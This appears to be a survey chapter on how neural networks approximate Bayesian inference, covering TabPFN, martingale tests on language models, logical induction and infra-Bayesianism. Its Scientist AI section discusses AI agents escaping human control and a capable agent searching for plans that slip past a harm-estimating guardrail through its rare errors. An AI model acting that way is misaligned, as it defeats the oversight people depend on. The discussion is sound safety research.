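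Let $c$ be the observations the network sees, and let $p(y \mid c)$ be the proportion of simulated sequences starting with $c$ that continue with $y$. The average loss after $c$ is

$$-\sum_y p(y\mid c)\ln q(y\mid c) = -\sum_y p(y\mid c)\ln p(y\mid c) + D\big(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second is a relative entropy, which is zero if $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise, so the forecast with the lowest average loss is $p(y \mid c)$. By Bayes' rule, hypothesis $h$ generated a fraction $P(h \mid c)$ of the sequences that start with $c$. Therefore

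$$p(y\mid c) = \sum_h P(h\mid c)\,P(y\mid h,c),$$

which is the posterior predictive. The network never sees which hypothesis produced the data, and nobody has to compute the denominator in Bayes' rule. The designer only has to be able to sample from the prior.

Take a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After three heads in four tosses, the posterior predictive probability of heads is

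$$\frac{\int_0^1\theta^4(1-\theta)\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta} = \frac{1/30}{1/20} = \frac23.$$

Among 60,000 simulated runs of five tosses, about 12,000 have three heads in the first four, and the fifth toss is heads in about 8,000 of those. A network that forecasts heads on the fifth toss with probability 3/4, the frequency of heads in the first four, has an average loss of 0.654 on these runs. A forecast of 2/3 has a loss of 0.637, so training moves the network towards 2/3.

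The argument identifies the best possible forecast, but a real network may be too small to represent it, or training may not find it. Amortisation also does not remove the worst-case hardness of inference. One pass through a moderately sized network takes little time, so if the usual conjectures hold, its forecasts must be poor on some problems.

### Prior-data fitted networks and TabPFN

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to whole datasets. The resulting model, called a prior-data fitted network, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It takes a set of labelled examples and a new input, and outputs a distribution over the new input's label. It omits the part of the transformer that records the order of its inputs, so shuffling the examples cannot change the prediction.

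The first test used Gaussian processes, which are priors over smooth functions with an exact formula for the posterior predictive. The network's forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the smoothness and scale of the functions are also unknown, there is no exact formula, and the network came closer to the posterior predictive than two standard approximations did. Once trained, it was more than 200 times as fast as one of them and at least 1,000 times as fast as the other, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method.

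TabPFN applies the idea to tables, such as a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for the diagnosis. Its prior is a program that builds a random causal model, in which some variables determine others, and generates the rows of a table from it. The user gives the trained network a real table with some labels missing, and the network fills them in without further training.

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) reported in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*) that TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform, on classification, a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours. The main rivals were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees and had dominated tabular data for 20 years.

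Later versions accept much larger tables. The sizes in the table below come from *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, which develops the model. Where the table gives two parameter counts, the first is for classification and the second for predicting numbers.

| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| Version 2 (*Nature*, January 2025) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 and 11 million |
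| TabPFN-3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 and 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. It beats AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many conventional models, by 130 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. It also takes a fifth of the time. For tables with more than 128,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5's running time grows with the square of the number of rows.

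Conventional methods still do better in some cases. On a second benchmark, Prior Labs found that carefully tuned simple neural networks did best on the largest tables, and on tables where the rows to predict come from a later period or a new group, such as a hospital not in the training rows. TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these networks on tables of up to 100,000 rows. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost, a popular version of gradient-boosted trees, scored higher than TabPFN-3 on two large hospital datasets (0.819 against 0.792, and 0.792 against 0.759), but lower on smaller datasets about diabetes and heart disease.

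Prior Labs responded to such weaknesses partly by changing the program that generates the tables so that it produces more wide and grouped data. An engineer can change the behaviour of a network like this by changing the prior and training again. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the network's stated confidence depends on the prior as much as its predictions do.

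### Networks trained on random programs

The prior can be far more general than a collection of causal models. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the output of random programs for a universal Turing machine. A perfect network trained on all programs would reproduce Solomonoff's mixture, but the researchers had to limit the programs' length and running time. They concluded that such data can teach networks general strategies for prediction. Feder and Urbanke (2026) report in *Learning Source Structure* that, in a simpler test, Grau-Moya and colleagues' networks reached the same loss as context tree weighting when trained on sequences from random suffix trees.

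A low loss is only indirect evidence about what a network has learned. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that a network can predict well without using Solomonoff's prior, which weights programs by their length.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked how much of Solomonoff's guarantee survives if a network only approximates the mixture. Let $\eta$ be the network's extra log loss in bits, added up over the whole sequence and averaged over the prior. In an environment $\mu$ with prior weight $w_\mu$, the total squared error of its forecasts is at most about

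$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu} + \frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right).$$

The first term resembles Solomonoff's bound. The second can be very large in a rare environment, and Li and Teng proved that some approximations have errors of this size. Suppose the mixture gives a sequence's opening a probability of one in a million. A network could match the mixture everywhere else but forecast 50/50 for each of the 10,000 bits after that opening. This raises its average loss by at most 0.01 bits, which a developer would hardly notice. But in an environment that always produces that sequence, all 10,000 forecasts are uninformative. Averaged over the prior, the extra squared error is at most 0.69$\eta$, so a network can do very well on a broad benchmark and still fail badly on a rare task.

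The choice of universal machine has little effect on the exact mixture's forecasts, but it can greatly affect those of an approximate one. If the interpreter between two machines is 500 bits long, Li and Teng's bound multiplies $\eta$ by as much as $4^{500}$, so the guarantee is useless in practice. A developer who knows which rare tasks matter can include more of them in training. If those tasks make up a tenth of the training data, their bound depends on $10\eta$, however rare they were in the original prior.

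### Tests on small networks with known priors

If researchers choose a prior simple enough to solve exactly, they can compare a network's forecasts with the correct ones. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained a small transformer on codes that replace each of 20 symbols with another, without repeats. A perfect Bayesian who has seen some of the replacements considers all the unused symbols equally likely to be the next new one. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such codes and the transformer trained on only 100,000, so it could not have memorised the test codes. Its forecasts were within about 0.001 nats of the exact ones in relative entropy.

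Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on coins with a 0.2 or 0.8 chance of heads and another on coins with any bias. They then tested both on the same tosses of coins from the narrower set. Knowing the narrower prior should save 2.290 bits over 256 forecasts, and the first transformer saved 2.293. Harder structure required larger networks. In one test, each symbol stood for a pair of independent variables under a code that changed with every sequence. A two-layer transformer did no better than a Bayesian unaware of the pairs, while an eight-layer one with more training came within 0.003 bits of the exact answer.

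*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) describes a network that had to judge whether a code on 16 symbols was a rotation, which shifts every symbol by the same number of places, or an arbitrary code. Two examples that fit a rotation favour it by 15 to 1, and three favour it by 210 to 1. The network did this fairly well when the symbols were always the numbers 0 to 15. When the researchers renamed the symbols in every sequence and listed their order at the start, it failed completely, even with 112 times as many parameters. Renaming the symbols does not change the answer Bayes' rule gives. The network had learned to do the arithmetic on fixed symbols but could not combine it with looking up what each symbol meant.

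### Martingale tests on language models

Nobody chose the prior of a general language model, so researchers cannot compare its forecasts with a known exact answer. They can still test it for properties that every Bayesian forecaster has. One is the martingale property, which applies to data whose order does not matter. It requires that adding observations sampled from the model's own forecasts to the data does not change the next forecast on average.

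After three heads in four tosses, the Bayesian in the earlier example forecasts heads with probability 2/3. Suppose it imagines a fifth toss, drawn from its own forecast. It imagines heads two thirds of the time, which raises the forecast to 5/7, and tails one third of the time, which lowers it to 4/7. The average forecast is still 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3. If the average changed, the Bayesian would be treating its own imagined tosses as evidence.

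In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. They gave each model 50 coin tosses and had it generate more. Most of the models passed when the test covered the next 25 tosses, but failures were more frequent when it covered the next 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve. Some models' uncertainty also shrank more slowly than it should have as the amount of data increased. Falck and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn from their prompts in a Bayesian way.

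Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models break the rules of Bayesian prediction but argue that this makes the models' forecasts only slightly worse. After 256 tosses, the forecasts of two Qwen2.5 models were 0.020 and 0.011 bits worse than a Bayesian's, once the researchers mixed in a 1 percent uniform forecast to rule out probabilities of zero. The models' forecasts were also closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequency, especially when there was little data.

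These findings are compatible, and which one matters depends on how an agent uses the forecasts. For a single prediction, an error of 0.02 bits is negligible. An agent that plans by simulating long futures from its own forecasts, as MC-AIXI-CTW does, is more vulnerable to such errors because each simulated observation influences the next.

Networks trained to make decisions show the same pattern. In theory, a transformer trained to name the best lever in many different bandits should learn Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis from the posterior and takes the best action under it. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested such networks and two variants that also predict rewards. All of them changed their choices when the researchers rearranged the evidence in ways that should not matter, and the two variants also failed the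 martingale test. These violations occurred even when the networks' performance closely tracked that of Thompson sampling, and forcing a network to ignore the order of the evidence did not remove them.

### A forecast without a posterior

A trained network gives the agent a forecast but not the posterior behind it, so the agent cannot tell whether a forecast of 0.5 comes from randomness in the outcome or from a lack of data.

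Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recover some of the missing information by having the network continue a sequence many times. For a coin, the frequency of heads across the original tosses and one long continuation is one sample from the network's implied posterior over the bias. They tested this on a transformer trained with a uniform prior, giving it 32 tosses with five heads. The samples closely matched the exact posterior, which has a mean of 0.18.

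The method assumes that the network's continuations are consistent in roughly the way the martingale tests check. Attempts to verify this for TabPFN have been inconclusive because they need too many samples. The user also has to know which quantity to calculate from each continuation, which is obvious for a coin but not for a hypothesis that nobody has thought of.

A network's implied prior may differ from the one its designer intended. Aswadi and colleagues trained networks to fit lines to data, using a limited set of true lines. When the set had only eight lines, the network's implied prior was concentrated on those eight. When it had many more, the network's implied posterior moved towards the broader distribution from which the researchers had drawn the set, even though keeping to the training lines would have given a lower loss.

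One reason a network can fail outside its training prior is that even an exact Bayesian with the same prior would fail there. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on sequences of 64 symbols, each representing a pair of independent variables, and then scrambled the symbols' meanings. They calculated that a Bayesian with the original prior would lose 2.237 bits per symbol compared with someone who knew the true source, however long the sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer was losing 2.309 bits.

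The second reason is that training does not constrain a network's forecasts on data it never encounters. The log loss is an average over data drawn from the prior, so forecasts made after a sequence that has zero probability under the prior do not affect it. When Aswadi and colleagues gave their eight-line network data from an unfamiliar line, the recovered posterior matched neither the one based on the eight lines nor the one based on the broader distribution. They could not tell whether the network or their sampling method caused the mismatch.

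### Scientist AI and a posterior over explanations

A network can also learn to generate hypotheses. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), because they fear that highly capable AI agents with their own goals could escape human control. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate hypotheses that explain the data, ideally in proportion to their posterior probabilities. The other would answer questions by averaging over those hypotheses. Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail, estimating the probability that another system's planned action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

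Bengio's group had already developed a suitable training method, called generative flow networks. For any one explanation $h$ of evidence $e$, a computer can often calculate the score $P(h)P(e \mid h)$, even when it cannot sum the scores of all explanations. A network builds explanations piece by piece, producing $h$ with probability $q(h)$. In the simplest version, training adjusts the network and a single number $Z$ to reduce

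$$\big(\ln Z + \ln q(h) - \ln P(h)P(e\mid h)\big)^2.$$

If this is zero for every explanation, then $Z\,q(h) = P(h)P(e \mid h)$. The probabilities $q(h)$ sum to one, so $Z$ equals the sum of all the scores, and $q$ is exactly the posterior. For the coin with a 0.5 or 0.8 chance of heads, the scores after two heads are 0.125 and 0.32, so training should bring $Z$ to 0.445 and the two probabilities to 0.28 and 0.72.

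Researchers have used the method on much smaller problems than the proposal requires. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu et al., 2022) trained a network to sample graphs for Bayesian networks, and its samples closely matched the exact posterior on problems small enough to list every possible graph. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu et al., 2023) trained language models to sample the reasoning steps that connect a question to its answer. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI.

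The network may miss important explanations. Training only corrects the probabilities of explanations that the network or its exploration procedure produces, so a good theory that neither produces has no effect on the loss. The Gibbs sampler that never leaves its starting state has a similar problem. The network must also be able to express the true explanation, which is the realizability requirement again.

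Li and Teng's result concerns networks that predict sequences, but a guardrail can also have a small average error and still make large errors in rare situations. These errors matter more for a guardrail than on a benchmark, because a capable agent looking for plans that the guardrail will approve may find exactly those situations. Averaging over theories could also obscure a plausible theory that predicts disaster. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and others, 2024) addresses this problem by giving extra weight to plausible theories that predict harm. Its bounds assume access to the true posterior, which an amortised network only approximates.

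A system without goals can still be harmful in some uses. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to achieve an aim and carry out the answers, and the person and the system together would be an agent.

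## Logical induction and uncertainty about unproved statements

An agent with a well-trained network can forecast quickly, but some questions can only be answered by a long calculation. Until the calculation is done, the agent has logical uncertainty about the answer. Bayes' rule doesn't address this kind of uncertainty, because it assumes that the agent has already worked out what every hypothesis implies. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method that treats probabilities as market prices and revises them as the calculation proceeds. Unlike Solomonoff induction, this method can be carried out exactly by a program, but it is far too slow to use.

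### Logical omniscience

Let $D$ be the claim that the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π is a 7. A sensible person who cannot check would give $D$ a probability of about 0.1, but probability theory forbids this. It requires $P(A) \le P(B)$ whenever $A$ implies $B$. An agent that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore give $D$ a probability of 1 if $D$ is true, because the axioms then imply $D$, and 0 if $D$ is false, because they then imply its negation. To do this, the agent has to know whether the digit is a 7. Being certain of everything that follows from one's beliefs is called logical omniscience.

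A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose money. That argument also requires omniscience, because a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can take money from anyone who offers 10-cent tickets on it.

One fix is to require $P(A) \le P(B)$ only after the agent has proved that $A$ implies $B$. This permits too much, because the agent could assign probability 0.9 to each of the ten possible digits before it has proved anything.

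### Probabilities for every sentence at once

Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, looked for a prior over all the sentences of a formal language that can express ordinary mathematics. They wanted it to agree with deductive logic and to let evidence confirm general claims, such as "all ravens are black". The Gaifman condition, named after the logician Haim Gaifman, gives a general claim the same probability as all its instances together:

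$$P(\forall x\,\psi(x)) = \lim_{n\to\infty} P\big(\psi(1)\wedge\dots\wedge\psi(n)\big).$$

The Cournot condition requires a positive probability for every sentence that could be true, except those that could be true only because of objects the language cannot name.

Suppose the claim that all ravens are black has a prior probability of 0.1. The claim implies each of its instances, so after $n$ black ravens its posterior probability is 0.1 divided by the prior probability that the first $n$ ravens are all black. Under the Gaifman condition, the divisor falls towards 0.1 and the posterior rises towards 1. Without that condition, the divisor might level off at 0.2, and the posterior would never exceed 0.5 however many black ravens were observed. Without the Cournot condition, the prior could be zero, and the posterior would then stay at zero whatever the evidence.

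Hutter and colleagues proved that probabilities satisfying both conditions exist. These probabilities do not help with the digit of π, however, because they obey the laws of logic in full. Once the axioms have probability 1, every theorem does too. Computing them would mean deciding which sentences are provable, which no program can do in general. A program can approximate Solomonoff's forecasts, but Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no program can approximate these probabilities.

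Garrabrant and colleagues therefore gave up the Gaifman condition. Their method may keep confirming instances of a general claim forever without assigning the claim probability 1.

### Prices and traders

In logical induction, the agent publishes a price for every sentence each day. If the price is 50 cents, anyone may buy or sell a share in the sentence for that amount. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. By day $n$, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

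A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy on each day $n$, in time polynomial in $n$. The strategy specifies how many shares to buy or sell at every possible set of prices, and it must be continuous, so a tiny change in price cannot cause a jump in the order. Without this requirement, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, and no price would bring the trader's order to zero. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must order nothing at some price in between.

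The prover may never settle a sentence, and a market that paid out only on proofs would price the sentence's provability rather than its truth, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's holdings in every plausible world, meaning every assignment of true or false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved so far. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If the prover then shows that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The trader has gained at least $5, even if the prover never settles either sentence.

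A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. Let $T_i$ be its trade on day $i$ and $W(\cdot)$ the value of its holdings in world $W$. The trader exploits the market if the set

$$\Big\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\; n\ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n\Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. This weakens the ban on Dutch books by considering only bookmakers with limited computing time. Someone who happens to know one far digit of π may win 90 cents, but a single win is not an unlimited gain.

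### The algorithm

To construct such prices, the algorithm first lists the traders. Each entry pairs a program with a polynomial, and the list covers every such pair. The algorithm runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trade that day. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on the list, and on day $n$ the algorithm uses the first $n$ entries.

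Next, it limits their losses. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down each copy's orders so that the copy cannot lose more than its budget in any plausible world. It combines all the copies into one "trading firm", giving the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. The most the firm can lose, in dollars, is

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\,b = 2.$$

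The algorithm can compute the firm's order even though there are infinitely many budgets, because on any given day all sufficiently large budgets leave a trader's order unchanged.

Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm cannot profit. Consider a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, keeping it between $0 and $1. This rule is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, and neither kind of trade can earn a profit.

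For example, suppose only two traders are interested in a sentence, and their budgets do not restrict them. At price $p$, the first orders $0.9-p$ shares and the second orders $0.3-p$, where a negative order means selling. Summed over all budgets, their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. The firm's order is $\tfrac12(0.9-p)+\tfrac14(0.3-p)$, which is zero at a price of 0.7.

The theorem does not give the prices, so the algorithm tries one set of fractions after another as prices until it finds a set at which the firm would gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$ in any world. The firm's gains over all days therefore add up to less than 1 dollar.

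Suppose some trader could exploit these prices. One of its copies would have a budget large enough never to restrict it. The firm includes a fixed fraction of that copy, and all the other copies together lose at most $2, so the firm's gains would also be unlimited. But the firm gains less than $1 in total, so no such trader exists.

### Why prices anticipate proofs

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and it takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs. For each input $n$, the sentence "on input $n$ the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and running the program proves it, though for the hundredth sentence this might take until day one million. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the probability that a logical inductor assigns to the $n$th sentence on day $n$ still tends to 1. This holds for any sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time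 program can write down, however long their proofs are.

To see why, suppose the price of the day's theorem falls below 90 cents on infinitely many days. The following trader would exploit the market.

The trader never holds more than one share in total of theorems whose proofs it has not yet detected, so each day it can buy at most one share minus those holdings. If the day's theorem costs 90 cents or less, the trader buys the full amount allowed. If the theorem costs 95 cents or more, it buys nothing, and in between it buys a proportionate amount, which keeps the strategy continuous. Each day it also spends a limited number of steps checking the prover's output, so it may detect a proof late, but it eventually detects every proof.

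Let $S$ be the total number of shares the trader has bought so far. Each cost at most 95 cents. All except at most one share's worth are in sentences the trader knows to be proved, and these are worth $1 each in every plausible world. Its net worth in dollars is therefore at least

$$0.05\,S - 1.$$

The trader can never lose more than $1, so we only need to show that $S$ grows without limit. Suppose it did not. Then the trader would buy less than half a share in total after some day. Eventually, it would have seen proofs of everything it bought before that day, so its allowance would be more than half a share. The next time the price fell below 90 cents, it would buy more than half a share, which is a contradiction. So $S$ grows without limit and the trader exploits the market, which the criterion rules out. The same argument works for any threshold below $1.

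Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might start trusting Srinivasa Ramanujan's new claims before proving them, after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

A similar argument explains the forecasts for π. It uses a sequence of digits so far apart that no trader can always compute the $n$th one before day $n$. If no strategy can pick out a subsequence in which 7s are unusually common or rare, a trader who buys "this digit is a 7" for less than 10 cents will profit in the long run, and so will one who sells for more. The price on day $n$ of the claim about the $n$th digit therefore tends to 10 cents. Once the prover settles the claim, its price moves to zero or one dollar.

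The market can also price sentences about its own prices. For the sentence "on day $n$ this sentence's price will be below 80 cents", the price on day $n$ tends to 80 cents as $n$ grows, and it stays so close to 80 cents that no trader can profit from guessing which side it will be on. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability and predict sequences at least as well as Solomonoff's mixture.

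### Running time and the lack of finite guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues give no formula for the algorithm's running time, which they call "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions. The running time is certainly enormous. With 30 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about $10^{60}$ sets of prices to try, and each set must be checked against up to a billion combinations of true and false. Deciding which of these combinations are plausible is itself a satisfiability problem. Whole cents may also be too coarse, because by day 30 the firm is allowed to gain at most a billionth of a dollar.

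Using weaker traders would make the algorithm faster, but the prices would reflect fewer patterns. The paper describes the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016), calls the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)".

The other problem, which a faster computer would not solve, is that the guarantees don't apply by any particular day. The price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ tends to 1, but the criterion doesn't limit how long this takes. Changing the prices on any finite number of days also leaves the criterion satisfied, so an agent could publish arbitrary prices for a billion days and still satisfy it. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the price of one particular claim, such as $D$, on any given day.

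No program can compute a bound on the delay for every theorem. Suppose one could calculate, for any sentence and any price below $1, a day after which the sentence's price must stay above that level if the sentence is a theorem. You could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching its price. The search would eventually find a proof if one exists, and the price of an unprovable sentence would settle below $1 and so eventually violate one of the bounds. But no method can decide provability for every sentence, so the program cannot exist.

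Restricting the sentences or the traders might allow useful bounds, but Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how running time relates to speed of convergence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) still listed the lack of effective estimates of the computation required as a gap in the theory. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest using only very fast traders in a narrow domain and finding approximate prices by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, but they had not tested this.

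*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a polynomial-time estimator for a much narrower question, how often a logical circuit outputs "yes" over all its possible inputs. The estimator takes a circuit and a set of mathematical arguments about it. If an argument proves that two circuits output "yes" equally often, the estimator must give both the same estimate. It uses a linear model of the circuit's behaviour on individual inputs. But someone has to supply the arguments, and including one for every input could make the running time exponential in the size of the circuit.

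### Bounded inductive rationality

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does not make decisions, and it cannot focus its computation on the sentences relevant to a particular decision. An agent could try to maximise expected utility using the algorithm's prices as probabilities, but it would need to estimate the rewards it would have received from options it does not take. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid this by judging an agent only on the rewards it receives.

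In each round, their agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. A hypothesis also recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must satisfy two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

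Suppose the agent can choose in each round between a known payment $x$ and a distant binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly $x$. That promise always holds, so from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least $x$. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, they pay 0.5 on average and the promise holds up in testing, so the agent's estimate must also be at least 0.49. The same is true of any promise below 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of $x$ and 0.5 on average, which requires taking the payment when $x$ is above 0.5 and the digit when it is below.

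Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Small allowances let it bid again later, so a run of bad luck does not exclude it permanently.

This agent needs far less computation than a logical inductor. If each hypothesis takes on the order of $g(t)$ steps in round $t$, the agent takes on the order of $g(t)\,q(t)$, where $q$ can be any function that grows to infinity, however slowly. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no agent can meet the criterion in $g(t)$ steps, except in trivial cases. But if $q$ grows slowly, the agent can run few hypotheses per round. With $q(t) = \log_2\log_2 t$, it can run only about four in round one million. The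 agent's guarantees also hold only in the limit.

The theory can handle offers that depend on the agent's own choice. Suppose the agent can take a certain reward of 0.5 or choose a second option, which gives 1 if the agent's program takes the 0.5 in this round and nothing otherwise. Choosing the second option therefore always gives nothing, and an agent that meets the criterion learns to take the 0.5 almost every time. Its regret against the best fixed option is 0.5 a round, because regret is calculated as if the agent could have switched to the second option and received 1. An agent that alternated between the options would halve this regret to 0.25 a round, but it would also halve its reward. Oesterheld and colleagues reject low regret as a requirement of rationality partly because of cases like this.

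Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a game where each would gain by defecting if the other's choice were fixed. They can also settle into almost any other pattern of play that gives each agent more than it could guarantee with a fixed choice, so the criterion allows cooperation but does not ensure it. Whether the theory can improve real systems is an open question in the paper.

### Testing forecasters by arbitrage

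Arbitrage, or profiting from conflicting prices, is also a practical way to test language models that forecast events. We can check now whether a forecast about 2028 conflicts with the model's other forecasts, even though we can't score it before 2028. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures a conflict by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

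Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and gives its opposite 0.6. In the kind of market they use, a trader who moves the price of a claim from $a$ to $b$ earns $\ln(b/a)$ dollars if the claim is true and $\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}$ if it is false. By moving the two prices to about 0.449 and 0.551, the trader earns about one cent whether or not the event happens. For forecasts $p$ and $q$ of an event and its opposite, the largest guaranteed profit is

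$$-2\ln\!\Big(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\Big).$$

Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to 0.1 less than 1, but they allow a guaranteed profit of nearly six cents. The measure gives more weight to errors in probabilities near 0 or 1.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to forecasters based on eight language models from 2024 and counted a profit of one cent or more as a failure. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets of related questions, drawn from forecasting websites and news articles. The researchers compared the results with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened. They excluded forecasters that did worse than answering 0.5 to every question.

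More consistent forecasters were also more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 for some checks. One of the most informative checks tested whether the probability of $P$ times the probability of $Q$ given $P$ equals the probability of both. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes the check on opposites but fails this one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. A forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still wrong about the world. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which will show whether the correlation holds over longer periods.

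They then tried to improve a forecaster by removing its inconsistencies. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until a trader can no longer profit from the differences. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the program had used, but no better on other checks, and they were no more accurate.

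## Infra-Bayesianism and the first agent built on it

A forecaster whose probabilities never conflict can still be badly wrong if the true environment is outside its hypothesis class. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning agents for that situation. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges each set by the worst case it allows. Kosoy and Alexander Appel posted the theory online in 2020, under the names Vanessa and Diffractor, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* and the posts that follow it. They first had to find a new way to update on evidence, because the obvious way makes an agent abandon its plans.

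### How evidence can reverse a plan

Ellsberg's urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow. Let $b$ be the unknown probability of drawing black, between 0 and 2/3, so that the probability of yellow is $2/3 - b$. Before the draw, a maximin agent prefers a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", because the first guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning and the second guarantees only a 1/3 chance.

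Someone now draws a ball, tells the agent that it is not yellow, and offers to swap the agent's bet for the other one. The simplest way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it, which gives

$$P(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{1/3}{1/3+b},\qquad P(\text{black}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{b}{1/3+b}.$$

The first probability ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the second from 0 to 2/3. With yellow excluded, the agent's bet wins only on black, whose probability could be as low as 0. The other bet wins on red, whose probability is at least 1/3, so the agent swaps.

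An agent that always responds like this halves its guaranteed chance of winning. It wins if the ball is yellow, because it then keeps its first bet, and if the ball is red, because it then swaps. The probability of winning is therefore $1-b$, which may be as low as 1/3, whereas refusing to swap would have guaranteed 2/3. Before the draw, the agent would pay a fee to stop itself from reacting to the news.

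A decision rule is dynamically consistent if an agent that receives evidence still wants to follow the plan it preferred beforehand. Expected utility with Bayes' rule has this property, but maximin with the simple update does not. Kosoy told Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP that a maximin plan often hedges between possible outcomes. Updating each distribution separately discards the outcomes that didn't happen, which removes the reason for the hedge.

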